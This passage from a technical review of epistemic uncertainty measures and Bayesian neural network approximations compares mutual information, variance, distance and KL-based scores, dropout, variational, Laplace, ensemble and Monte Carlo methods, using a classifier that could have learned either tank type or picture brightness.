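Changing the formula is easier than changing the prior. Schweighofer and colleagues propose replacing mutual information with the pairwise KL divergence. They object that mutual information uses the posterior average as the true prediction, even though there may be no model with posterior weight that makes that prediction. For the tank in sunshine, the average is 0.5, which neither rule gives.

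With two rules, the pairwise score is 2w(1 − w) times the divergence between them, if the divergence is the same in both directions. For predictions of 0.95 and 0.05, the score is 1.91 bits at equal weights, 0.076 bits at a weight of 0.01 and 0.0076 bits at 0.001. The last two values are about twice the mutual information, so the score falls almost as fast as mutual information when the weight shrinks. If the rules are completely certain of opposite labels, the score is infinite at any weight above zero. If they are less certain, the score at a given weight depends on how extreme their probabilities are. For a rival with a weight of 0.001 to score 0.71 bits, the mutual information at equal weights in the example above, each rule would have to give the label it doesn't favor a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁷.

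Label-wise variance, from Sale and colleagues, is one of two other proposals that stay finite. It treats each label as a yes-or-no question, computes the variance of the probability of "yes" across hypotheses, and sums these variances over the labels. Unlike the variance formula for numerical outcomes, it detects any disagreement between hypotheses, because the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no answer. The measure satisfies A5 and the strict version of A3, but its epistemic part does not satisfy A2.

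The distance measure in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* asks how much probability would have to move, on average, to make all the hypotheses agree on one prediction:

epistemic uncertainty = ½ × minimum over q of the average of (sum over y of |p(y) − q(y)|)

Here p is a hypothesis's prediction and q is the common prediction. When two rules make opposite predictions with certainty, the minimizing q is the prediction of the rule with more weight, so the score equals the smaller weight. The table compares the measures for this case and for the uniform belief about a coin. It scales each measure so that two opposed rules with equal weight score 1.

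| Measure | Rival at 0.1 | Rival at 0.01 | Rival at 0.001 | Uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.469 | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0.28 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Distance | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The distance measure gives the uniform belief the highest relative score, which partly answers Wimmer and colleagues' complaint about ignorance. It is also the least sensitive of the three measures to a rival hypothesis with low weight. Mutual information is the most sensitive, but a rival with a weight of 0.001 still doesn't stand out from ordinary noise.

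Experiments show no clear winner either. Schweighofer and colleagues used four methods of sampling networks on two sets of unusual photographs, and measured how often an unusual photograph scored higher than an ordinary one. The pairwise score did better than mutual information in seven of the eight comparisons. Its largest gain was from 0.694 to 0.813, and its one loss was from 0.890 to 0.880. But it did poorly in a later study, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), in which Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues tested measures for choosing which handwritten digits to label. The pairwise score was among the worst, and mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures. They also note that, within their framework, only a comparison with the posterior average guarantees a finite value.

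Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and tested whether they could use label-wise variance to recognise images from other data sets. It scored close to mutual information, with 0.882 against 0.895 in one test and 0.761 against 0.760 in another. The measure is useful in practice because it shows which classes the networks disagree about. In one scan of a cancer patient, the ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but high epistemic uncertainty about lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor would know which classes needed more labelled scans. These experiments gave every sampled network equal weight, so they do not test what happens to a rule with a weight of one in a thousand.

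### Decisions that do not average over weight

Instead of averaging over hypotheses, a learner can ask whenever any plausible hypothesis disagrees with the others. KWIK learning works this way, so a hypothesis's weight has no effect once it is in the plausible set. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, if the set contains both tank rules, the learner asks about a bright picture of a US tank, regardless of whether the type rule's prior was 0.5 or 0.001.

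If the N rules give definite answers and the person never errs, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions, because the person's answer to each question eliminates at least one rule. The inputs need not resemble the training examples, since the learner answers only when the surviving rules agree, and one of them is correct by assumption.

A flexible hypothesis set is a problem because it almost always contains a hypothesis that disagrees with the others. Suppose each picture has ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible pictures, and every way of labelling them is a hypothesis. For any picture without a label, exactly half of the surviving rules label it "US" and half label it "Soviet", so the learner has to ask about all 1,024 pictures and never generalises. A useful set must exclude contrived rules such as "sort by tank type, except in this one picture", which requires some judgement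 of plausibility. A prior that favours simplicity could do this, but a cut-off strict enough to remove the contrived rules may remove the intended one too.

Dropping the assumption that one hypothesis in the set is correct also requires many labels. Taylor and colleagues cite a variant of KWIK that tolerates some violations of that assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

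Arbital's page suggests another way to find a rival hypothesis without comparing weights. The system would "blank out" the concept it has learned, then try to learn a substantially different one from the same data. If blocking brightness led it to tank type, and tank type fit the examples equally well, the system would have found the ambiguity regardless of the prior odds. The page poses this as a question and gives no algorithm. The system would need a way to tell whether a second rule is really different or just brightness under another description.

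Bengio and colleagues keep the posterior but use it to decide which theories to consider. They want to block an AI system's action if a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of causing harm. They motivate this with the example of a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. If the one correct member is in the minority, a committee that averages its votes can approve a dangerous action, while the most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the true probability. Their recommended method for data that may change over time has three steps.

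1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Compute the probability of harm under each theory in this set, and reject the action if the highest value exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee follows from a fact about exact posteriors. When data come from the true theory, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, that theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true one.

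For the tank classifier, a wrong label counts as harm. Suppose the type rule is correct, has a prior of 0.01, and gives the tank in sunshine a 0.99 probability of being American. A guarantee with 95% confidence needs α below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The type rule passes step 2 easily, and the estimated probability of harm from answering "Soviet" is 0.99. The classifier therefore refers the picture to a person. It would do the same with a prior of 0.001 if the user lowered α to match.

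A simpler version in the same paper lacks this property. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm estimate. If the type rule has a posterior probability of 0.001, its product is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001. The brightness rule's product is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the method uses the brightness rule's harm estimate and lets the wrong answer through. The guarantee for this version assumes independent samples from a fixed source and theories that predict different observations. The two tank rules violate the second assumption.

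Choosing α is the main practical problem, because a user who knew the prior of the true theory would already know a good deal about which theory was true. A very small α is safe but causes many false alarms. Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward vectors. With α close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like an ordinary posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Every reward vector had the same prior probability, so the experiment did not test the case where the prior disfavours the true theory.

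Credal sets address the choice of prior. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the learner considers acceptable. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes a learner that starts from a set of priors, updates each one by Bayes' rule, and obtains a set of average predictions. One motive is that a uniform prior can't distinguish a learner who knows nothing from one who knows that all the possibilities are equally probable. With a set of priors, ignorance appears as a wide range of predictions.

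They discuss two measures of that range. One is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of any prediction in the set. The other, the generalised Hartley measure, extends a count of the possible answers to sets of probabilities. With two labels, it reduces to the width of the interval of probabilities for either label. If the acceptable priors give the type rule any weight from 0.01 to 0.5, and both rules predict with certainty, the probability of "US" for the tank in sunshine ranges from 0.01 to 0.5. The Hartley measure is then 0.49 bits, and the difference in entropies is 0.92 bits. More pictures from the same two days leave both values unchanged, because the odds under each prior do not change.

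The Hartley measure registers the rival here because at least one acceptable prior gives it substantial weight. If every prior in the set gives the type rule a weight between 0.001 and 0.01, the measure falls to 0.009 bits. Admitting every possible prior would solve that problem but stop the learner from learning. However many examples counted against the coin rule, which gives every picture even odds, some prior would have favoured it strongly enough to outweigh them.

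## Dropout and factorised Gaussian posteriors

With three hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a neural network, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis, and even a network for reading handwritten digits can have over a million weights. The posterior probability of any one setting depends on p(D), the probability of the training labels averaged over all settings. Trying only ten values for each of a million weights would mean averaging over 10^1,000,000 settings. We can't work out the average algebraically either, because, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, the form of a network is not suited to exact integration.

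Two of the most common approximations to the posterior are factorised Gaussians, which use a separate Gaussian for every weight, and dropout, which randomly removes units. Both take little compute, but they can miss the disagreement that an ambiguity detector is meant to measure.

### The nearest member of a simple family

Variational inference starts with a family of distributions that are easy to sample from. An optimiser then finds the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior, KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)). Nobody can compute this divergence directly, since the posterior is unknown, but an identity gets round the problem:

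log p(D) = [average over q of log p(D | θ) − KL(q ‖ p(θ))] + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the bracket lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the bracket never exceeds log p(D). Statisticians call p(D) the evidence and the bracket the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

The first term in the bracket measures how well hypotheses drawn from q fit the training labels. On its own, it would concentrate q on the single best-fitting hypothesis. The second term penalises q for moving away from the prior, including by concentrating on fewer hypotheses than the prior does.

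The table shows both terms, in bits, for the twenty tank pictures and the three rules with equal priors.

| Distribution q | Fit | KL from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half type rule, half brightness rule | −0.29 | 0.58 | −0.87 |
| Brightness rule only | −0.29 | 1.58 | −1.87 |
| 45% type, 45% brightness, 10% coin rule | −2.26 | 0.22 | −2.48 |

The even split is the exact posterior, so it has the highest possible bound. Leaving out the type rule lowers the bound by 1 bit, while giving a tenth of the probability to the coin rule, which fits badly, lowers it by 1.6 bits. This asymmetry has a large effect when q can have only one peak. If two good regions of weights lie far apart, a wide peak puts probability on the bad settings between them, so a narrow peak on one region usually gives a higher bound. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), who defend the factorised Gaussian in *Liberty or Depth*,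 accept that variational inference is essentially mode-seeking.

### A mean and a spread for every weight

Bayes by Backprop, introduced by Blundell and colleagues, gives each weight its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The weights are independent under the approximate posterior q, so q is called factorised, or mean-field. Training adjusts both μ and σ for each weight, so there are twice as many parameters to learn as in an ordinary network.

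1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set the weight to μ + σ × ε.
3. Run the network on some training examples and compute the loss, plus the penalty for departing from the prior.
4. Compute how the total changes with each weight, as in ordinary training, and use the result to adjust μ and σ.

To make a prediction, the program draws several complete sets of weights and runs the input through each resulting network. The sample estimate of mutual information can be computed directly from the outputs.

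On handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had an error rate of 1.32% with Bayes by Backprop, 1.36% with dropout and 1.88% with neither. The choice of prior mattered more than the choice between the two methods, since the Bayes by Backprop error rose to 2.04% when a plain Gaussian prior replaced a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Blundell and colleagues also fitted a noisy curve. Where there were no data, an ordinary network produced one extrapolation with almost no variance, while the Bayes by Backprop intervals widened.

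### Random masks as samples

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. It switches off a random selection of units for each example during training, and normally all units are used at prediction time. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time and treating the varying outputs as samples from an approximate posterior. They justified this by arguing that dropout training already performs variational inference in a deep Gaussian process.

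A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function determines how similar the outputs at two inputs tend to be. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes, with the output of each as the input to the next.

1. Choose a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random hidden units.
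2. Approximate that average with a finite number of units. Each layer of the process then becomes a network layer with a random weight matrix W.
3. Let q consist of matrices of the form W = M × diag(z), where each entry of z is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. A zero removes a column of M, which switches off one unit. Training adjusts only M.
4. Write out the ELBO. Estimating the fit term with one random mask z per training example gives the ordinary dropout loss. The KL term is approximately a penalty on the squared entries of M, which is the familiar weight decay.

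Anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay could therefore obtain uncertainty estimates without retraining it, by running the input through the network T times with a new dropout mask each time. For a numerical output, the prediction is the mean of the T outputs, and the predictive variance is their variance plus a constant for noise.

Gal and Ghahramani tested this on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, the network's prediction was absurd with or without the masks, but using the masks showed that the prediction was uncertain. The amount of uncertainty depended on the type of unit. It was so small for networks with tanh units that Gal and Ghahramani plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

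The fourth step is an approximation because dropout gives probability only to isolated points in weight space, and such a distribution has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous posterior. The dropout objective is therefore not strictly a lower bound.

### What independence costs

A model with two weights shows what these families leave out. It has two hidden units: type, which is +1 for a US tank and −1 for a Soviet one, and dimness, which is +1 for a dim picture and −1 for a bright one. The model's score is w₁ × type + w₂ × dimness, and its target is +1 for "US" and −1 for "Soviet". Both weights have standard Gaussian priors, and the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.1.

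The two units agree on every training picture, so the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. The score for the US tank in sunshine is w₁ − w₂, and the data contain no information about this difference. The table gives the standard deviation of the score for an ordinary picture and for the tank in sunshine, after one training picture and after twenty. The dropout row assumes that each unit is off half the time and that there is no weight decay.

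| Posterior | Ordinary, after 1 | Sunshine, after 1 | Ordinary, after 20 | Sunshine, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dropout | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Only the exact posterior distinguishes the two pictures. Under it, w₁ can be high if w₂ is low, and this correlation represents the ambiguity. The factorised Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent the correlation and has to make both weights narrow to keep their sum accurate. More pictures from the same two days then make it more confident about the picture they provide no information about.

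David MacKay wrote in 1992 that the factorised approximation was "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp answered in 1993 that it was unclear how much the approximation loses, because training might find a version of the network in which assuming independence does little harm. Andrew Foong's talk *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* contrasts the two positions.

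### Confidence between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) formalised MacKay's concern as theorems in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They require that the approximating family contain a good approximate posterior and that training find it. Their first two theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

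When dropout is not applied to the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however far apart they are.

The proof is short. The first layer has fixed weights, so only the output weights w_i and possibly the output bias b are random. They are independent, so their variances add:

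Var f(x) = sum over i of Var(w_i) × (output of unit i)² + Var(b)

The input to each ReLU unit is a linear function of x, so the square of its output is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other. This shape is convex, and so is a sum of such shapes with positive coefficients. Correlated weights would add cross terms, which can be negative and so could make the variance rise in the middle.

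The result for factorised Gaussians is a little weaker, because the first layer is random too. Suppose a line joins inputs p and q and passes through the origin, and r is a point on it closer to the origin than either. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same holds for a line that crosses one of the coordinate planes at a right angle, with distance to that plane replacing distance to the origin. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, the limit is 0.14. Neither theorem depends on the prior or the training method, so better training cannot remove the limits.

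These theorems do not cover the tank in sunshine. If type and dimness are the two inputs, the training pictures form clusters at opposite corners of a square. The blurred tank in middling light is at the centre, where the limits apply, but the tank in sunshine is at a third corner, where the variance may be large. The theorems do establish that independence between weights restricts the predictions, whatever the values of the weights.

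A convex variance is not necessarily an error, since exact inference in a linear model also produces one. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with two references. The first was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from very nearly the exact posterior. The second was the limiting Gaussian process, which a Bayesian neural network approaches as its layers grow infinitely wide, and which has exact formulas. On two clusters of points in the plane, with 50 hidden units, the two references gave almost indistinguishable results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout and the factorised Gaussian gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them, so the error came from the approximations rather than the model.

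### Depth makes better answers possible but not likely

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove in their third theorem that, with either family, a sufficiently wide network can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function simultaneously, as closely as desired, on a bounded region of inputs.

For factorised Gaussians, the construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. The weights leading to them have almost no variance, so each unit computes an essentially fixed function of the input. The first unit computes the desired mean, up to a constant, and its output weight is almost exactly 1. The second computes the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the product of the unit's output and this weight varies by the right amount at every input. For dropout, the theorem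 fails at any depth if the inputs are also dropped.

Training did not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues measured overconfidence as the standard deviation of the limiting Gaussian process divided by that of the approximation, at 300 points along a line through both clusters. Between the clusters, the approximations were often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and extra layers did not help. Foong and colleagues then started training from weights whose mean and variance matched a good reference. Further training on the ELBO again removed the uncertainty between the clusters, which suggests that the objective is part of the cause.

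They also tested the practical consequences on the Naval data set, which has 11,934 records about naval propulsion plants, with 14 inputs per record. They started each model with five labelled records and added 50 more, always choosing the record with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the resulting error on held-out records with the error when the 50 were chosen at random. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

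| Method | 1 layer, active | 1 layer, random | 4 layers, active | 4 layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the factorised Gaussian learned well from random records (0.15) and almost nothing from the ones it selected (0.94). It never selected from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and selected too often from those at the edge. Dropout failed because its uncertainty about a cluster stayed high even after it had received many labels there, so it kept selecting the same records. With four layers, active selection was roughly as good as random selection for both approximations, while it cut the Gaussian process's error by two thirds.

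Foong and colleagues picked this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result provides little evidence about how common such failures are. The experiment does isolate the cause of the failure, because the limiting Gaussian process represents the same kind of network with exact inference.

### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

Dropout's persistence on the Naval clusters fits a result that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The dropout distribution stays the same if every training example is repeated the same number of times, because the dropout objective averages the loss over examples and this repetition doesn't change the average. For example, dropout's standard deviation in the two-weight table is 0.47 after one picture and still 0.47 after twenty.

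Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It assumes a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the weight decay should shrink as the training set grows. That adjustment would not help in the two-weight model, because the model has no weight decay and its persistent variance comes from the dropout masks.

One reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes how Concrete Dropout does this by replacing the on-off masks with continuous values during training, so the optimiser can adjust the rate along with the weights. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it comes with no guarantee about the error relative to exact inference.

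Tuning the dropout rate also doesn't fix the uncertainty about the tank in sunshine. In the two-weight model, the variance is a sum of squared unit outputs, which are the same for both pictures. Lowering the rate as data accumulate would shrink the uncertainty about both equally, so dropout would make the same mistake as the factorised Gaussian.

Many users still choose the rate by other means. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a grid search for the highest accuracy gave a rate of 12.5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples is a sensible criterion for a classifier, but it does not measure whether the size of the disagreement is right, and that size depends on the rate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports that, for a model of a given size, a lower dropout probability gives lower predictive uncertainty. In the two-weight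 model, changing the rate from 50% to 12.5% would cut the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.25 on the same data.

### Doubts about the Bayesian interpretation

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) go further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* and call the method essentially non-Bayesian. They fitted a curve built from ten weighted bumps, for which the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout can switch each bump on or off, so its posterior consists of 1,024 (2¹⁰) curves. The true curve was not among them, so it had zero probability.

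That result is less serious than it sounds, because any finite set of sampled networks gives the true function a probability of zero, even if the samples come from the exact posterior. A more serious problem is where dropout puts its 1,024 curves. Le Folgoc and colleagues show that the many peaks of dropout's posterior are simply the trained weights with some entries set to zero, although they say part of the method's appeal is that this posterior seems faithful. The peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one, and when it has two, dropout cannot match them because moving one of its peaks also moves the others.

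They suggest a different reading, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating it. Each weight gets an on-off switch with a prior probability. The method then uses a single best value for the weight and samples the switch from its prior, as if there were no data. On this reading, Osband and colleagues' lemma is to be expected.

### The case for depth

Farquhar and colleagues accept the theorems for one hidden layer but argue that they matter little for large networks. They reason that the distribution over functions is what matters, and that a deep network can turn independent weights into correlated effects.

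In the two-weight model, for example, we can replace the units with one that outputs (type + dimness)/√2 and another that outputs (type − dimness)/√2. The possible scores and their prior probabilities stay the same, but the training pictures now determine the first weight and leave the second at its prior, so the exact posterior is factorised. Its standard deviation for the tank in sunshine is 1.41. An additional layer that learned these combinations would make the approximation exact, much as Hinton and van Camp expected. Maximising the ELBO would also favour the new units, because the bound is 5 bits higher with them after twenty pictures.

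Farquhar and colleagues proved that a factorised network with two hidden layers and enough width can match the whole predictive distribution of any well-behaved regression model, not just its mean and variance. They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers, then fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with correlations between weights and one without. The loss from ignoring correlations was large in shallow networks and almost vanished in deeper ones.

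On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, factorised methods were about as accurate as those with correlations. Both scored 78.6% in one pair of networks, and the factorised method scored 80.0% against 79.1% in another. But the factorised methods' confidence was less reliable. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.046 against 0.020 in the first pair and 0.057 against 0.028 in the second.

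Farquhar and colleagues also object to specific parts of Foong and colleagues' evidence. The bound for factorised Gaussians weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. With ten dimensions, it allows the variance in the middle to be 1,024 times the average at the surrounding points. The theorem limits the variance of a classifier's raw scores, but not how often sampled networks choose different labels. Foong and colleagues' experiments also used small networks and little data. In Farquhar and colleagues' own demonstration on a curve, a network with three hidden layers became less certain where there was a gap in the data, though less so than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

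These are good reasons not to extend the one-layer theorems to image classifiers, but they do not show that factorised networks detect ambiguity. The ImageNet scores are for pictures like those in the training set, on which two rival rules would make the same predictions. The sampling experiment covered only one peak of the posterior, by design, so it tests whether one peak has a simple shape, not whether the approximation omits others.

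Recent results on dropout agree with those of Foong and colleagues, though again on small problems. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with sampled weights were less certain in the gap and beyond the data, while dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. The dropout networks had two hidden layers, so the convexity theorem does not explain the result. In a second test, with two inputs and a hole in the data, dropout made large errors inside the hole, but its variance did not increase there.

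When Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks trained from different random starts, the uncertainty in the gap reappeared, because the networks differed most where data were scarce. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg say that dropout and variational networks both underestimate uncertainty because they stay around one peak of the posterior. They add that dropout is still a widely used baseline and a lightweight option when computing power is limited.

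### Two rules in one approximate posterior

Suppose one group of weight settings gives the type rule and a distant group gives the brightness rule. A factorised Gaussian has a single peak, so stretching it over both groups would also cover the settings between them, which probably fit the training pictures badly. Leaving out one of two equally probable groups lowers the ELBO by only 1 bit, so maximising the ELBO will usually produce a Gaussian that covers the settings for just one rule.

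A deep network could store both rules and use one weight as a switch, with positive values selecting tank type and negative values brightness. A Gaussian centred on zero for that weight would give each rule half the probability. Farquhar and colleagues observed a milder version of this in a three-layer network trained on pictures of clothing. They examined 20 entries of the matrix that relates outputs to inputs near a given picture, and the distributions of 12 had several peaks, though each weight's distribution had only one. But a second rule does not improve the fit to the training labels, and the KL term penalises the weights that store it, so training would tend to remove it, much as it removed the uncertainty that Foong and colleagues had built in.

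Dropout draws all its samples from one trained network, so both rules must already be present in that network's units, as they are in the two-weight model. There, one mask in four keeps only the type unit and gives the tank in sunshine a score of +0.67, and one in four keeps only the brightness unit and gives −0.67. With a hundred units of each kind, however, nearly every mask keeps about half of both, so almost every sample gives a score near zero, and the standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.07. A classifier that turned these scores into probabilities would give "US" about 0.5 under nearly every mask. Predictive entropy would be high and mutual information almost zero, as for the blurred tank. Mutual information would also be close to zero if the network had learned only brightness.

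## Posteriors with several modes

A factorised Gaussian that covers the weight settings for one tank rule usually misses those for the other, because the two groups lie far apart. Each group is a mode, a region of weights that fits the training data better than the settings around it. Rival hypotheses tend to occupy different modes. The hidden units respond to hulls and turrets in a network that sorts by tank type, but add up pixel values in one that sorts by brightness.

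### Different weights, same function

Many modes of a network's posterior represent the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A posterior spread evenly over all these orderings would be very wide in weight space, but its mutual information would be zero for every input, because mutual information depends only on the predictions, which are identical. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore use "mode" to mean a distinct function rather than a distinct setting of the weights.

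Modes can also be connected to each other. The fit becomes poor midway along a straight line between two separately trained networks, but researchers have found a curved path of well-fitting parameter settings between every pair they have tried. When Fort and colleagues followed such a path, accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predicted labels changed. Such a path might lead from the type rule to the brightness rule through rules that mix the two.

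### The curvature of one peak

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to a single mode. It starts from an ordinary trained network, whose weights θ* are at a peak of the posterior, and measures how quickly the posterior falls away in each direction:

log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ* | D) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*)

Here A is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(θ | D) at θ*. The right side is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance A⁻¹, up to a constant. The Gaussian therefore has a large variance in directions where the posterior falls slowly.

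In the two-weight tank model, the peak is very sharp along w₁ + w₂, which the training pictures determine, and broad along w₁ − w₂, which only the prior limits. The Laplace approximation gives a standard deviation of 1.41 for the tank in sunshine, which is exact because the posterior in that model is Gaussian.

For a network with a million weights, A has a trillion entries. Modern versions simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that users can add them to a network after training. However, keeping only the diagonal of A in the two-weight model would reduce the standard deviation to 0.03, the same error the factorised Gaussian makes. Even the full matrix describes the posterior only near θ*, so if the network with weights θ* sorts by brightness, a separate peak for tank type doesn't affect the result.

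### Training several networks

Deep ensembles search for several modes by repeating the training. The method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) has three steps.

1. Create several networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. The default is five.
2. Train each network separately on the full training set, in a different random order, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.
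3. Average the networks' predicted probabilities, and measure disagreement by each network's KL divergence from that average.

When the networks are weighted equally, the mean of those divergences is the mutual information. Bagging, an older method, trains each network on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the results worse.

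In one experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Adding networks to the ensemble raised predictive entropy on the letters much faster than adding dropout samples did, and dropout still gave very confident predictions for some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

Fort and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better because their members learn different functions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and then ran them on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the divergence among five networks for each of five ways of obtaining them.

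| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with some correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 0.034 |

Networks trained from separate starts disagreed eleven times as much as samples from the factorised Gaussian. The disagreement formula sums the five divergences from the mean without dividing by five, which does not affect this ratio. The Gaussian came from the last stages of a training run rather than from variational inference, so the comparison does not test Bayes by Backprop directly.

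Samples taken farther from a trained network disagreed with it more, but they were also less accurate. This disagreement is not evidence of ambiguity, because the less accurate networks are not rival hypotheses that fit the data. Networks trained from separate random starts combined accuracy and disagreement better, both on CIFAR-10 and on two harder sets of photographs.

### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

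Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Foong and colleagues used as a reference for small networks, draws samples from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability.

1. Give the particle a push of random strength and direction.
2. Simulate its movement in many small steps. Each step requires the slope of the landscape, computed from the whole training set.
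3. Take the new position as the next sample, or keep the old one, with probabilities that correct for errors in the simulation.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied this method to a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They offered the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical tool.

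Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains of samples from different starting points. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on test photographs, a single chain varied almost as much as the three chains together, but some individual weights differed greatly between chains. They infer that the posterior has connected regions containing many different functions, which one chain can explore. On some photographs, a chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the correct label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it one near 0. The two tank rules disagree in the same way about the tank in sunshine.

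These checks used test photographs similar to the training ones. Two rival rules would agree on such photographs, so a chain could miss one of the rules entirely and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that a sampler may never find a region that holds most of the probability.

The table shows the percentage of images for which methods that need less computation predicted the same label as the near-exact samples, both on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and on copies corrupted by noise, blur and other damage. The first row compares one chain with the other two. Stochastic-gradient sampling is related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but needs less computation because it estimates the slope from small batches of data.

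| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Same label, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Same label, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

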